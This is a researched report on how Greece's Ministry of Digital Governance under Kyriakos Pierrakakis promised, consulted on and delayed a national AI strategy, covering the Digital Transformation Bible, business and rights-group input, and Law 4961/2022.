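# Kyriakos Pierrakakis and the Drafting of Greece's National AI Strategy

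## Pierrakakis, the new ministry and the call for an AI strategy, 2019–2020

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals for artificial intelligence and the actions, bodies and money meant to reach them. Between October 2017 and February 2020, sixteen members of the European Union, counting the United Kingdom, published one, but Greece did not. In December 2020 its Ministry of Digital Governance, led by Kyriakos Pierrakakis, announced that it would write such a strategy, and in September 2021 Pierrakakis said the plan was ready to present. The AI plan that the Greek public could eventually read, written by a committee advising the Prime Minister, came out in November 2024.

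The ministry was created only in July 2019. It became known for putting Greek paperwork online rather than for AI, and that work shows much about how Pierrakakis thought the state should use technology.

### The minister

Pierrakakis, who was 35 when he took office, trained in both computing and public policy. The European Commission's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*, an official biography, lists a computer science degree from the Athens University of Economics and Business, a master's in public policy from Harvard's Kennedy School and another in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After his studies, according to the OECD's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*, a speaker's profile, he did research at MIT's centre for energy and environmental policy, coordinated innovation at the institute Athens Information Technology and advised the Greek economic development ministry. He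 then became director of research at diaNEOsis, an Athens think tank focused on Greece's economic and social reconstruction.

Pierrakakis came from the centre-left. The Delphi Economic Forum's profile *Kyriakos Pierrakakis* lists him as a member of the socialist party PASOK's political committee in 2012 and a candidate for the European Parliament in 2014. He also sat on the Greek delegation that negotiated with the "troika" of bailout lenders. By the 2019 election he was working with Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the leader of the centre-right New Democracy party, on a plan to digitise the state.

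New Democracy won that election on 7 July 2019, and Mitsotakis appointed Pierrakakis two days later. His formal title was Minister of State, though English-language biographies call him Minister of Digital Governance or Minister of State and Digital Governance. Mitsotakis set out his duties the day he was appointed, in the Greek government's *Ανάθεση αρμοδιοτήτων στον Υπουργό Επικρατείας* ("Assignment of powers to the Minister of State", 2019). The decision made Pierrakakis responsible for planning and carrying out policy for the country's digital transformation, retraining the workforce for that purpose, promoting electronic government across the whole public sector, and running the new ministry. He held the post until 2023, when he left for other cabinet offices.

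### What the ministry controlled

The Greek government's *Σύσταση, συγχώνευση, μετονομασία και κατάργηση Υπουργείων και καθορισμός των αρμοδιοτήτων τους* (2019), a presidential decree, created the ministry on 8 July 2019, the day before Pierrakakis's appointment. It abolished the old Ministry of Digital Policy, Telecommunications and Information and moved most of it into the new one. The general secretariat that ran the state's central information systems came from the finance ministry, and the electronic procurement system came from the economy ministry. The ministry for administrative reform transferred the units responsible for electronic government and for the citizen service centres, the walk-in offices where Greeks collect certificates. Pierrakakis also gained supervision of the post office, the space agency, the national research and education network and the company that ran the social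 security system's computing.

The general secretariat for research and technology moved from the education ministry to the development ministry. The digital ministry therefore held the state's computers and much of its data, but not responsibility for research policy. This division matters more for an AI strategy than for electronic certificates, because AI strategies usually deal at length with laboratories, research and scientific talent. Neither the decree nor the Prime Minister's decision mentions artificial intelligence.

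Pierrakakis described the design some years later in *Kyriakos Pierrakakis MPP 2007*, an interview with the Kennedy School's HKS Magazine. It put the government's scattered computing departments "under a single roof", which he said took a lot of preparation before the election. The minister also received legal powers, including a veto over all state digital procurement and the power to make the state's datasets work together. Explaining the summer's reorganisation bill, the regional newspaper Parianos Typos wrote that the old ministry had become a buyer of electronic systems and that the new one was supposed to abolish queues by linking the state's databases and scrapping needless procedures.

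The ministry also had substantial telecommunications duties. On 30 April 2020, it announced that the frequency map for 5G mobile networks was ready, a step towards the spectrum auction, according to the China-CEE Institute's *Greece social briefing* (2020).

### Paperwork first

The best evidence of what Pierrakakis wanted at the start is the Ministry of Digital Governance's *Βίβλος Ψηφιακού Μετασχηματισμού 2019-2023* (2019). This 67-page draft was the first version of the Digital Transformation Bible, the digital strategy that the ministry finished in December 2020. It is dated July 2019, the month the ministry was created, which fits his account of a plan written before the election.

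In the draft, the ministry said the problem was that too many bodies shared responsibility for electronic government, their projects overlapped, and nobody set measurable goals for the whole. Greece ranked 26th of 28 countries in the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index for 2019. In a 2018 survey by the Greek statistics office, nearly half of respondents looked up information about public services online, but only 29 percent had used a digital service even once in a year.

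To remedy this, the ministry proposed central control through a single, binding management model for all central and general government, with quarterly targets and a committee of digital directors from every ministry meeting every three months. It also adopted the "once-only" principle, under which citizens give the state a piece of information once and public offices then share it. In the draft's example, parents would declare a birth once, and the family record, the child's insurance cover and the birth benefit would follow without another form. In return, citizens would be able to see which offices held their data, who was looking at it and why.

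The draft's table of contents has no heading for AI. Among its eighteen design principles, the closest to AI is a suggestion that machine translation might help make public websites bilingual. This is not very surprising in a document about certificates and registers, and most public uses of AI need linked, well-kept data anyway. But it suggests that the original plan did not include AI in any developed form.

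The ministry launched the gov.gr portal on 21 March 2020, during the pandemic lockdown. The European Commission's *Digital Public Administration Infographic Greece* puts the number of services at launch at 507 and describes them as all the services that the state then provided digitally. The portal therefore began by gathering existing services in one place, so the figure does not show how many the ministry had built in the previous eight months.

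Euronews' *Greece begins digital odyssey as coronavirus crisis sparks innovation* (2020) reported a new electronic prescription service and a mobile platform that let the cabinet work remotely. Pierrakakis told the broadcaster that digital services were already in the government's programme, "which we decided to speed up". In May he told The Associated Press that his target for the rest of 2020 was 200 or more new services, or about one every day, in an interview published as Protothema's *Back in recession, Greece puts faith in digital overhaul* (2020). On 2 July he told an online conference that the portal had 575 services, as reported in Protothema's *Greece* (2020). That is about two new services every three days since the launch, a little behind his target. He also told the conference that Greece could not become digital overnight.

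The May interview is the fullest statement of his views from this period. "Our compass is Estonia," he said, a country where by his count people could do everything online except marry, divorce and buy a house. He wanted officials to think in terms of life events instead of departments, and his example was again a birth. Until February 2020, getting a social security number for a newborn had meant visiting five public services. Now the hospital handled it automatically and the parents got a text message. Within a year, the ministry had delivered part of what it promised in its July 2019 draft.

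The American-Hellenic Chamber of Commerce (AmCham Greece) published an account of the government's first year of digital reform that names the same two priorities: simpler procedures and systems that can exchange data. Pierrakakis told HKS Magazine that digital transactions with the state rose from 8.8 million in 2018 to 772 million in 2022. Some of that increase must reflect closed counters and pandemic rules. In 2021, in the Athens-Macedonian News Agency report *Pierrakakis*, he said that the plan went back to 2018 and that the pandemic had "added the dimension of necessity".

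Pierrakakis's method was to centralise authority, copy a model that had worked abroad, pick a widely disliked procedure and fix it quickly. This suited gov.gr very well. It is less clear whether it suited an AI strategy, because a strategy has to settle priorities among ministries, universities, companies and the police, and a minister cannot release it one service at a time.

### The European timetable

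The pressure to write an AI strategy came at least partly from Brussels. In April 2018, 25 EU countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and Greece signed in May, under the previous government. In December 2018 the European Commission and the member states issued the EU Coordinated Plan on AI to align national and European efforts. According to *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, 2020), a survey for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, one of the plan's priorities was to encourage every member state to develop a national AI strategy by the end of 2019. Each strategy was to give investment levels and implementation measures.

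Countries were only "encouraged" to meet the deadline, so missing it broke no law, but the shared date made them easy to compare.

Van Roy sorted the contents of the published strategies into five policy areas, which give a fair idea of what Greece still had to produce:

- human capital, meaning AI courses in schools and universities and retraining for people already at work;
- the route "from the lab to the market", meaning support for research, for business use and for trials in public services;
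- networking, meaning partnerships between companies, universities and the state, and efforts to attract talent from abroad;
- regulation, including ethical guidelines and technical standards;
- infrastructure, meaning data and telecommunications.

Pierrakakis's ministry had a major role in the last of these and some responsibility for the first, through its duty to retrain the workforce. The rest would need other departments.

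According to Van Roy's comparison, 16 of the 28 countries had published a strategy by 25 February 2020, eight weeks after the target date. Cyprus and Latvia had done so only in the new year, so half of the 28 had published on time. Another five had a final draft, and Hungary had an action plan as a first step. The remaining six were "in progress": Belgium, Bulgaria, Ireland, Romania, Slovenia and Greece.

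Greece was therefore one of several countries that were late, and it was in the group with the least to show. "In progress" meant that a government had started consultations with working groups and was developing a strategy. Van Roy relied on national contact points and public sources for these labels, so the label alone is weak evidence of how much drafting anyone in Athens had done. Estonia, which Pierrakakis called his compass, had published its strategy in July 2019, the month he took office.

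In September 2019 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set up a committee to study a possible legal framework for AI. Greece sent officials from the foreign ministry and the Ministry of Digital Governance. In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI, especially its high-risk uses. Anyone drafting a Greek strategy would now have to anticipate European rules as well as set national goals.

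### Automated systems without a strategy

Greek public bodies had meanwhile started to use the technology. The main survey from the time is *Greece*, Chelioudakis's (2020) chapter in the *Automating Society Report 2020* by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Chelioudakis found no national AI strategy but a large number of automated systems, "especially on research projects". The qualification matters because much of the chapter lists research consortia, many of them with EU funding, and some never got past a trial. One project, iBorderCtrl, aimed to speed up checks on travellers at the EU's land borders. In its Greek pilot, border guards, police officers and project staff played the travellers, and apparently no real travellers took part.

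The police went beyond trials in spring 2019, when the company Intracom Telecom signed a four million euro contract with the Hellenic Police and the Ministry of Citizen Protection for a system called "Smart Policing". It was to combine face recognition, automated fingerprint identification, document authentication and searches of existing databases, so that officers could check a person's identity in real time during a stop. The company had 20 months to deliver it. Chelioudakis objected that Greece had no legal framework that authorized such checks or protected the people being checked. He also doubted that the checks were strictly necessary, as EU law requires for police use of biometric data.

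In 2019 about 50 police vehicles already carried number-plate cameras, each able to read 15,000 plates an hour, to find stolen cars and cars linked to crimes. Chelioudakis was concerned that the cameras might also record pedestrians and the details of innocent drivers. He wanted the law to specify the purpose of the processing, how long the police could keep the data and who could see them.

Greece could have written a law of this kind. It had had rules for driverless buses since 2014, after which the city of Trikala tested one at up to 20 kilometres an hour, but it had no legal framework for face recognition at police stops.

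Chelioudakis is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that petitioned parliament about iBorderCtrl and complained to the European Commission about Greece's data protection law of August 2019. But the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, the national regulator, agreed with the group on the central legal point. The law allowed decisions based solely on automated processing, even ones that harmed the person affected, if another law authorised them, but it did not require that other law to guarantee human intervention. In January 2020 the authority criticised this omission and found that Greece had transposed the EU rule poorly.

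The Smart Policing contract predated the Ministry of Digital Governance, and the police answered to a different minister. An AI strategy from Pierrakakis's ministry would have to cover systems that the ministry had neither bought nor run.

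## What the ministry promised in December 2020

In December 2020 Pierrakakis's Ministry of Digital Governance finished the Digital Transformation Bible (*Βίβλος Ψηφιακού Μετασχηματισμού 2020-2025*, 2020). The first draft had no heading for AI, but the finished version devotes eight of its more than 400 pages to AI, including a commitment to write a separate national AI strategy. According to the Greek news site Nextdeal, Grigoris Zarifopoulos, the deputy minister, coordinated the drafting team and worked closely with Pierrakakis. The ministry put the text out for public comment and adopted it by a ministerial decision published in July 2021.

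The ministry acknowledged that AI has no single definition. It used the term for a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and greater computing power, and that can learn and make decisions that until recently only people made, in pursuit of set goals. Taken literally, this means that a system has to learn to count as AI. Yet the ministry also included rule-based systems, which follow instructions that programmers write, and robotic process automation, software that copies a clerk's repetitive steps, though neither needs to learn. This inconsistency matters little in a list of projects, but ethical principles would need a clearer definition so that officials knew which of their systems the principles covered.

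### The $195 billion estimate

The ministry based its economic case on a single estimate that AI could add a cumulative $195 billion to Greek GDP between 2020 and 2035, but only if Greece organised the right conditions for it. The estimate comes from *Greece: With an AI to the Future* (2019), a study Accenture produced with Microsoft. Both companies had a commercial interest in AI adoption, since Accenture sells advice on it and Microsoft sells the technology.

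Accenture built its model with another consultancy, Frontier Economics, on top of a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson. The model treats labour as a range of tasks that either a person or a machine can do. To estimate how many tasks machines could take over, Accenture used research by Frey and Osborne on which occupations computers might automate, and adjusted the result for each country's mix of jobs and industries. It then compared Greek growth with AI to a baseline drawn from International Monetary Fund and Oxford Economics forecasts. The difference over the whole period, in constant 2010 prices, was $195 billion:

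- $78 billion from automating tasks;
- $88 billion from making existing workers and capital more productive;
- $29 billion from innovations spreading through the economy.

The total averages $13 billion a year over fifteen years. It was the smallest gain among the 32 countries in the study, though a ranking in dollars partly reflects the size of each economy.

The ministry presented the $195 billion as a reward for good policy, but Accenture expected that sum in its "conservative" scenario, in which existing investment and policy trends continue. To estimate the gain from doing more, Accenture scored each country on "national absorptive capacity", an index of how readily an economy takes up new technology, and gave Greece 24 percent. If Greece took extra measures and reached Portugal's 38 percent, the total would rise to $305 billion. By Accenture's estimate, better policy was therefore worth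 the additional $110 billion.

The ministry's general secretariat for information systems repeated the figure, again without the assumptions, in *1η Ετήσια Αποτίμηση Εφαρμογής της Βίβλου Ψηφιακού Μετασχηματισμού* (2023), the first evaluation of the Bible. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of generative AI in Greece* (2024), which Google commissioned, put the possible gain from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at €10–12 billion, or 6 percent of GDP, over ten years if adoption was widespread. The two estimates measure different things, so one cannot be used to check the other. Both are best read as what AI might be worth if many assumptions held.

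### Six actions and a strategy

The ministry wrote that it was responding to signals from business, researchers, think tanks and civil society, and that it wanted everyone to share fairly in the benefits of AI. It listed six actions among those that it was planning:

- writing the national AI strategy;
- creating a national network of AI centres of excellence;
- shaping the national data policy so that developers could use public data to train AI;
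- offering incentives to companies that develop AI, and helping them grow and find partners;
- training new scientists and retraining existing workers in digital skills;
- running education programmes to build the public's trust in AI.

It also hoped to use European Union schemes for large AI testing facilities and for digital innovation hubs, which help organisations adopt new technology.

The ministry first called for a study of the current situation, the needs of different sectors, and possible AI and large-scale data systems in fields such as health, the economy and agriculture. The strategy would then set the conditions for developing AI in Greece, including skills, trust, data policy and ethical principles for safe development and use. It would also identify national priorities, the areas where AI could do most to address social problems and support economic growth. Finally, it would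 set out actions based on those priorities, with measures that cut across sectors and at least one pilot application in each policy area.

That last requirement was the most concrete promise in the plan. The Bible divides government into seventeen sectors, from education and health to tourism and foreign policy. If the ministry meant these by "policy area", it was committing the strategy to at least seventeen pilots, including one in justice and one in migration and asylum. A wrong or biased decision in those two sectors can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in the country, so pilots there fit badly with the caution that the ministry recommended a page later.

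### The case for going slowly

In its strategy, which had 475 projects, the ministry said it thought AI could make the state more efficient and its services more personal, but warned that building AI applications should not become an end in itself. It saw a risk, with new technologies, of specifying solutions before identifying the problem or assessing whether the technology would help solve it.

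It then set out what the public sector would need before it could use AI well. Public bodies would have to share data with one another. Policymakers and civil servants would have to understand the technology's abilities and risks. To protect fundamental rights, contractors, data providers and the bodies running the systems would have to make commitments about which data they used. The state would also have to earn the trust of the people and communities affected by automated decisions. Greek offices had little of this in 2020, and the ministry's programme for linking the state's registers was still under way.

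The ministry therefore concluded that a mild, gradual introduction was best. Public bodies would start with pilots in areas with no risk to personal data and no risk of discrimination or bias in algorithmic decisions. The ministry's examples of suitable systems were those that learn from open public datasets, those based on rules, and those that require human oversight as the last step before a legally binding decision.

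The ministry wanted to start there so that civil servants could get used to the technology while mistakes would still do little damage, and so that the state would avoid harms that might be hard to predict, identify or measure. Going slowly would also leave time to finish the national strategy and for the European debate to produce legislation. In a footnote, the ministry mentioned the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and added that ethical rules cannot replace binding law.

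The argument is good, but a project can match one of its examples of a safe first pilot without meeting the principle behind them. A rule-based system can process personal data, and its rules can discriminate. An open dataset can reflect past discrimination. Having a human sign off on every decision does not remove personal data from the system, and that person may simply approve whatever the computer recommends.

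### The projects

The ten entries in the table at the end of the AI section are the strategy itself, the general aim of using AI in public administration, and eight specific projects. The ministry marked the strategy "short-term" and everything else "medium-term".

The largest project was a shared platform for AI and machine learning that other public-sector AI projects could build on. GRNET, the state company that runs the national research network, would build and operate it, and other bodies would help govern it. The ministry noted that the price of commercial cloud computing often discourages experiments, so the platform would offer affordable computing power, partly from the national supercomputer. It would also hold a public library of algorithms and models. Developers could take a model that worked in one policy area and adapt it to another, a technique called transfer learning. They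 could also test systems on the platform for robustness and security in controlled conditions, without exposing confidential data.

Four projects were about enforcement. Machine learning would help auditors find tax evasion, unpaid social security contributions and possible corruption in public contracts. A second system would help collect money owed to the state. A third would monitor data from meters that record fuel going in and out, and alert inspectors in real time to irregular patterns that might point to smuggling. The last would detect illegal building in forests and protected areas and on the shore.

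The other three dealt with documents and routine office work. Software that processes ordinary language would find references and amendments in Greek laws and help assemble the version in force, so that any citizen could look it up. It would also monitor the government gazette for changes that affected official procedures. A search platform would make it easier to find information in Diavgeia, the state's online repository of public documents, and would send automatic alerts to bodies such as the Court of Audit and the Ombudsman. Robotic process automation would take over repetitive clerical tasks and extend the life of old computer systems.

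The list contains surprisingly little that a citizen would use directly, given that the ministry was known for gov.gr. Legal codification and the Diavgeia search come closest. Half of the specific projects were meant to help the state catch offenders or collect debts. That is understandable in a country with a long record of tax evasion, but these are also the uses in which errors harm individuals.

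### Tax audits and the ministry's own test

The ministry presented all of these projects as consistent with its gradual approach. Tax audits are a good test of that claim because the ministry was fairly specific about them. It said machine learning would improve the targeting of audits and direct on-site inspections towards fraud.

The first difficulty is personal data. A model that ranks taxpayers by their likelihood of evasion has to use details such as their income, expenses and past penalties. Some taxpayers are companies, but many are individuals or sole traders, whose tax records are personal data.

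The risk of bias is just as real, because such a model is usually trained on past audits, and inspectors do not choose whom to audit at random. Suppose a town has 10,000 restaurants and 10,000 plumbers, and a fifth of each group evades tax. If inspectors have audited 1,000 restaurants but only 100 plumbers, they will have caught about 200 restaurants and 20 plumbers. A model that treats everyone not yet caught as honest will rate restaurants as ten times riskier, although both groups evade tax at the same rate. If inspectors follow these ratings, they will catch still more restaurants, and the next version's ratings will seem even better supported. Designers can correct for this, for example by auditing some taxpayers at random, but then they are managing a risk of bias that the first pilots were supposed to avoid.

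The project also doesn't fit two of the three examples, because tax files are not open data and machine learning is not a rule-based system. It could fit only the third, human oversight, since an inspector would still visit the business and examine the books, and an official could still make the final decision about any tax owed. But the ministry did not say that anyone had to review the model's choice of whom to audit, and an audit is a burden even for a taxpayer who turns out to owe nothing.

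Tax-audit targeting therefore fails the ministry's test for a first pilot, unless human review at the end is enough to excuse the use of personal data and the risk of bias. It might still be worth doing later, with safeguards, and the medium-term label leaves room for that. But legal codification has the same label, even though it works on published laws and a lawyer can check every result. The fuel project also looks fairly safe, since it deals mainly with quantities of fuel. A gradual approach would have put these two projects ahead of tax audits, but the ministry did not specify an order.

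### What the plan covered and what it left out

The Greek plan covers all five headings Van Roy used to sort other European strategies, mostly in a line or two each. Research was covered best, because the plan could draw on existing infrastructure. Just before the AI section, the ministry described an expansion of the national supercomputer to about three petaflops, or three million billion calculations per second, which it thought would cover researchers' needs for a few years. The ministry also promised centres of excellence for the scientists who would use it, but did not say how many, where or in which fields.

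The AI section contained one action on skills. The Bible had a separate programme of general digital training, including weekly computing lessons throughout secondary school and digital skills courses in every university degree. Retraining was also the only measure in the AI section for workers whose jobs might change. Accenture had advised policymakers to address AI's effects on income distribution. The ministry borrowed Accenture's growth figure, two-fifths of which came from automation, but did not take up that advice beyond a general commitment to share the benefits fairly.

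The most pointed outside criticism concerned ethics. On 18 December 2020 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis sent Pierrakakis an open letter with the comments it had submitted on the consultation draft. The group argued that AI could threaten equality, privacy, human dignity and free expression, and that Greece needed a strong regulatory framework. It asked the ministry to name the seven requirements in the European guidelines: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The published text mentions the seven in a footnote but does not list them. Most of them appear in the section's description of the shared platform or its advice on pilots, but as aims a project might have rather than as requirements.

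Homo Digitalis also noted that, in the draft's chapter on justice, the ministry proposed using AI for the "preparation of decisions". The group asked what this meant, and pointed to research showing that tools for predicting reoffending can be biased by sex or nationality. It also wanted more money and staff for the data protection authority. The ministry's position that only binding law would be enough was close to the group's own, but the AI section contains no proposal for a Greek AI law, because the ministry was waiting for the EU to act. The ministry also did not mention face recognition or the police in that section, although the Smart Policing contract was by then more than a year old.

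The ministry also did not consider risks from more advanced AI, such as systems that people might be unable to control or that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Its remark about hard-to-predict effects concerned public offices misusing a new technology. It looked at the economic gains from AI over the next fifteen years but did not try to look that far ahead for the dangers.

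The AI section has no budget for the future strategy or any of the projects, although the EU Coordinated Plan on AI had asked for investment levels. A separate chapter of the Bible covers governance and funding in general. By November 2023 the general secretariat put the cost of all the Bible's projects at about €7.5 billion. Its budget table has no separate line for AI, which falls within a €2.4 billion category that also includes digital skills, business support and supercomputing.

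The strategy had no deadline. The only indication of timing was "short-term", which the AI section does not define in months or years. GRNET was responsible for the shared platform, but the ministry did not name a unit or an official to write the strategy. That job went to a committee of academics and experts.

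## Consultation, drafting and missed dates, 2020–2023

The Greek public could comment on the ministry's promise to write an AI strategy, but apparently never on the strategy itself. The ministry posted the Digital Transformation Bible on opengov, the government's consultation website, and took comments until 23:59 on 17 December 2020, according to Nextdeal. The AI strategy was one of more than 400 projects in the document. Homo Digitalis sent its open letter the day after the consultation closed, with a copy to Zarifopoulos, the deputy minister.

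There is no sign of a second public consultation, on the AI strategy alone. The ministry instead consulted by invitation. It could have asked the public for ideas before it had a text, but the public could not comment on the draft itself, which was still unpublished at the end of 2023.

### The committee and the working group

On a web page about the Digital Transformation Bible, the ministry wrote that a "special committee of academics and experts of recognized value" was drafting the strategy. The committee's task followed the outline in the Bible. The ministry also mentioned a possible system for forecasting civil protection risks, which was not among its eight specific AI projects.

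The ministry did not name the committee's chair or members on that page, and no list has been found elsewhere. Greek public bodies normally have to post such appointments on Diavgeia, so the decision may be there. Without the names, it is impossible to tell whether the committee included anyone who knew about policing, labour law or data protection, or whether its members had business interests in AI.

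The Joint Research Centre gave a slightly fuller account in its June 2021 survey of European AI strategies. The ministry was coordinating the work, with help from major Greek stakeholders and from experts in Greece and the EU. It had also formed a working group of stakeholders to comment on current and planned AI initiatives and recommend a structure and content for the strategy. The Centre did not name the group's members either. The committee and the working group may have been the same people, but the descriptions suggest that the committee wrote the strategy with advice from the working group.

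Some other governments were more open about who did the work. Hungary's innovation ministry started an "AI Coalition" of public institutions, academics and technology companies in October 2018. The coalition released an action plan a year later and then drew up the strategy that the government published in September 2020. In February 2020, Hungary was only slightly ahead of Greece. In Estonia, an expert group led by the economy ministry and the Government Office presented its proposals in July 2019, and the economy ministry based its strategy on them. The Estonian strategy had deadlines, and the government expected to spend at least €10 million on it between 2019 and 2021.

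The electronic government conference ICEGOV 2021 lists a paper by Papadopoulos and Charalabidis, *Developing a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: The case of Greece*. Its title suggests that it may describe the drafting process, but the listing is only an index entry, and the paper's findings about the process and the draft could not be established. No other public source describes the draft's contents beyond the outline in the Bible.

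### What the employers wanted

The best-documented outside contribution came from SEV, the Hellenic Federation of Enterprises. SEV's *Πρόταση Εθνικής Στρατηγικής για την Ανάπτυξη της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2020) ("Proposal for a national strategy for the development of artificial intelligence") is dated 26 November 2020, three weeks before the Bible's consultation closed and before the government had published an AI strategy. It is about 160 pages long and includes an implementation timetable and a review of 21 other European countries' strategies. Greece and the European Social Fund co-financed the project that produced it.

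SEV wrote that Greece was in the early stages of preparing a plan, with no visible progress and no structured consultation with businesses or researchers. It added that sixteen EU countries were already carrying out strategies and five were in the final stage of design. Van Roy had given the same totals for February 2020, so SEV had probably not made a new count. Its complaint about consultation is stronger evidence, because SEV is one of the first organisations that a Greek ministry would be expected to consult about business and technology.

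The federation also criticised the businesses it represents. It put the share of Greek companies using AI at 3 percent, against 45 percent worldwide, though the gap may partly reflect differences in which companies the surveys covered. About 85 percent of Greek chief executives recognised the technology's potential, but 54 percent said it was not an investment priority. SEV thought companies were still investing in outdated systems, and that a shortage of usable public data and of computing power was also holding them back.

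SEV proposed seven goals:

- faster private investment in AI;
- better digital skills, especially in AI;
- more public investment in AI systems that improve services to citizens;
- powerful computers and suitable telecommunications networks;
- centres of excellence in universities and research institutes, working on problems with commercial uses;
- open public data;
- ethical rules that respect fundamental rights and the law.

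It divided these into 21 actions. The first step it proposed was a National AI Committee in which the state and the private sector would together coordinate the strategy, work with the ministries involved, shape the regulations and an ethical code, and evaluate the results. This would have made one body responsible for the strategy, which was missing from the Bible. It would also have let companies help write the rules for their own products and then judge how well the policy had worked. SEV's summary does not address that conflict of interest.

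Most of SEV's goals have a counterpart in the Bible, including the centres of excellence, the opening of public data and the training. This is weak evidence that the ministry was listening to SEV, since both drew on the same EU policies and the same Accenture study. But SEV thought conventional software could handle routine tasks just as well as AI, while the ministry had counted software for repetitive clerical work among its AI projects. SEV also gave an example of AI that citizens would use directly, and the ministry's list had nothing similar. Portugal's public services portal had begun using an AI system to talk to citizens in 2019, and in six months it completed more than 46,000 conversations without passing anyone to a civil servant.

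SEV publicised its ideas in a bulletin on 2 December 2020. It also put the proposal out for public consultation, which the ministry does not seem to have done with its draft.

### "Ready to present"

The Joint Research Centre reported in June 2021 that the strategy was in its final stage and that the government expected to release it that year. This is the only specific publication date traceable to the Greek side. The EU's target of the end of 2019 had already passed, and the Digital Transformation Bible had promised the strategy only in the "short-term".

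Pierrakakis went further on 29 September 2021, when he announced that Greece was ready to present a national plan for AI. He was speaking at an Athens Democracy Forum round table called "Democracy and Technology: Catch Me If You Can". *Digital Gov minister*, a report of a few sentences on the news site OT, carried the announcement and his assurance that the country would not "miss out" on the fourth industrial revolution. It gave no launch date or details of the plan.

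The two reports make it likely that a fairly complete draft existed by autumn 2021, but both seem to be based on the ministry's own statements. A minister can call a plan ready when the text is final, or when the main points are settled but other ministries have not yet agreed to them. No strategy had been published by the end of the year.

The next publication date to appear in print, 2024, is probably a mistake. It comes from an academic survey of AI in Greek defence, written around the end of 2023, which reported that the strategy was still not public and that the ministry would publish it in 2024. For the date, it cited two pages of the Joint Research Centre's 2021 survey, which give 2021. The defence survey may have drawn on information that it did not cite, but it is not good evidence that the ministry ever promised 2024. It also reported a belief that the unpublished strategy dealt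 with security and the military. The Centre's summary of the strategy's aims mentions neither.

### A law before the strategy

In July 2022, ten months after the minister's announcement, parliament passed Law 4961/2022, which set Greece's first general rules on the use of AI. *Hellenic Ministry of Digital Governance* (2025), an entry Greece supplied to the OECD's database of AI policies, summarises the law's purpose as protecting the rights of people and organisations and making the use of AI more accountable and transparent. The law covers the public and private sectors.

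Under the law, a public body must assess an AI system's likely effects before putting it into operation. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the data it uses, the kinds of decision it will make or support, and the risks to the people affected. The body must also publish basic information about the system, including when it started operating and how it works, and keep a register of the AI systems it uses. If the ministry adopted the machine-learning model it wanted for choosing tax audits, officials would have to consider the risk to wrongly targeted taxpayers before the first audit, and taxpayers would be able to find out that the model existed. Officials would also have to look for bias that comes from training the model on past audits, though the assessment would not by itself remove it.

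Private employers have a narrower duty. A company that uses AI in decisions about hiring, working conditions or performance must inform each worker or applicant before the first use and explain which factors the decision depends on. A courier whose shifts depend on a score, for example, should learn that late deliveries affect it. Medium-sized and large companies must also keep a register of the systems they use to profile consumers or evaluate staff.

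The law covered much of what the ministry had wanted the strategy to do about trust and ethics, but its list of legal duties did not set research priorities, allocate money or choose pilots. No strategy had been made public, but Parliament evidently still expected one, since the law provided for a coordinating committee, a second committee to supervise the national AI strategy, and an observatory to monitor AI activity in the country.

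It is unclear how much of this structure came into use. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a 2024 survey and interviews, describes three bodies very similar to those in the 2022 law: an interministerial committee for political oversight, a supervising committee inside the ministry for day-to-day coordination, and an observatory. The OECD attributes them to the Advisory Committee's Blueprint of November 2024 and does not mention the law in that passage. The similarity suggests that the Blueprint carried them over from the law. The OECD wrote that the observatory "will be developed", so it was apparently not yet working more than two years after the law passed.

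### The ministry's own review

In November 2023 the general secretariat for information systems published the ministry's first evaluation of the Digital Transformation Bible. The evaluation covers July 2021 to December 2022, so its figures were already old, and the ministry did most of the work in the last four months of that period. After merging some of the original 475 projects and adding new ones, the ministry counted 442. It reported that about 83.4 percent of them, or roughly 369, were under way or finished, and took this as a sign of success.

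The general secretariat defined six stages in the life of a project, from a one-page idea through preparation, tendering and a signed contract to a working system. The percentage counts every project past the first stage, whether it has only a budget and a half-written technical description or citizens already use it every day. It therefore shows that the ministry had started most of its projects, but not how many it had delivered.

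AI belongs to a group of 64 projects. The general secretariat listed 56 of them (87.5 percent) as in progress and chose the gov.gr portal as the group's flagship project. In its paragraph on AI, it restated a general aim of developing AI and connecting it with fields such as robotics and ethics. It did not mention the national AI strategy there or explain what had happened to the text that the minister had called ready two years earlier.

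Parts of the AI programme were moving ahead anyway. The ministry was planning a national model for managing public data, one of the main things AI developers needed, with about €5 million from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. New proposals included an AI tool for planning the public workforce and an AI upgrade to 112, the emergency number. According to the OECD, the recovery fund was also paying €21 million for Archimedes, an AI and data science research unit that opened in Athens in 2021. Officials could fund and start these projects without a published strategy, which may have made the strategy easier to postpone, although no document shows that anyone reasoned this way.

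### Why the strategy did not appear

The ministry does not seem to have publicly explained the delay. The dates rule out some explanations for parts of the delay, but they cannot show what ministers or officials were thinking.

Waiting for European law is the explanation best supported by the ministry's own writing. It may account for a delay to a chapter on regulation, but it is a poor explanation for holding back the priorities, the skills measures and the pilots. The ministry had argued in the Bible that a gradual approach would leave time for the EU to legislate. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the final regulation came only in 2024, so a cautious drafter could have found reasons to wait throughout this period. But Pierrakakis called the plan ready five months after the Commission's proposal, when he already knew roughly what the law would contain. Parliament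 then passed binding Greek rules without waiting for the final European text. It would be odd to wait for the EU before publishing a policy document, which is easy to revise, but not before passing a law.

The pandemic could have slowed the AI work in 2020, but it does not explain much of what followed Pierrakakis's remarks in September 2021, because the drafting was supposed to be over by then. The pandemic did take up the ministry's time. The ministry launched gov.gr during the first lockdown and organised or supported competitions for digital tools against the virus, which the Joint Research Centre listed in its 2021 survey. But it also finished the much larger Bible in 2020, and Hungary published its AI strategy in the middle of the pandemic.

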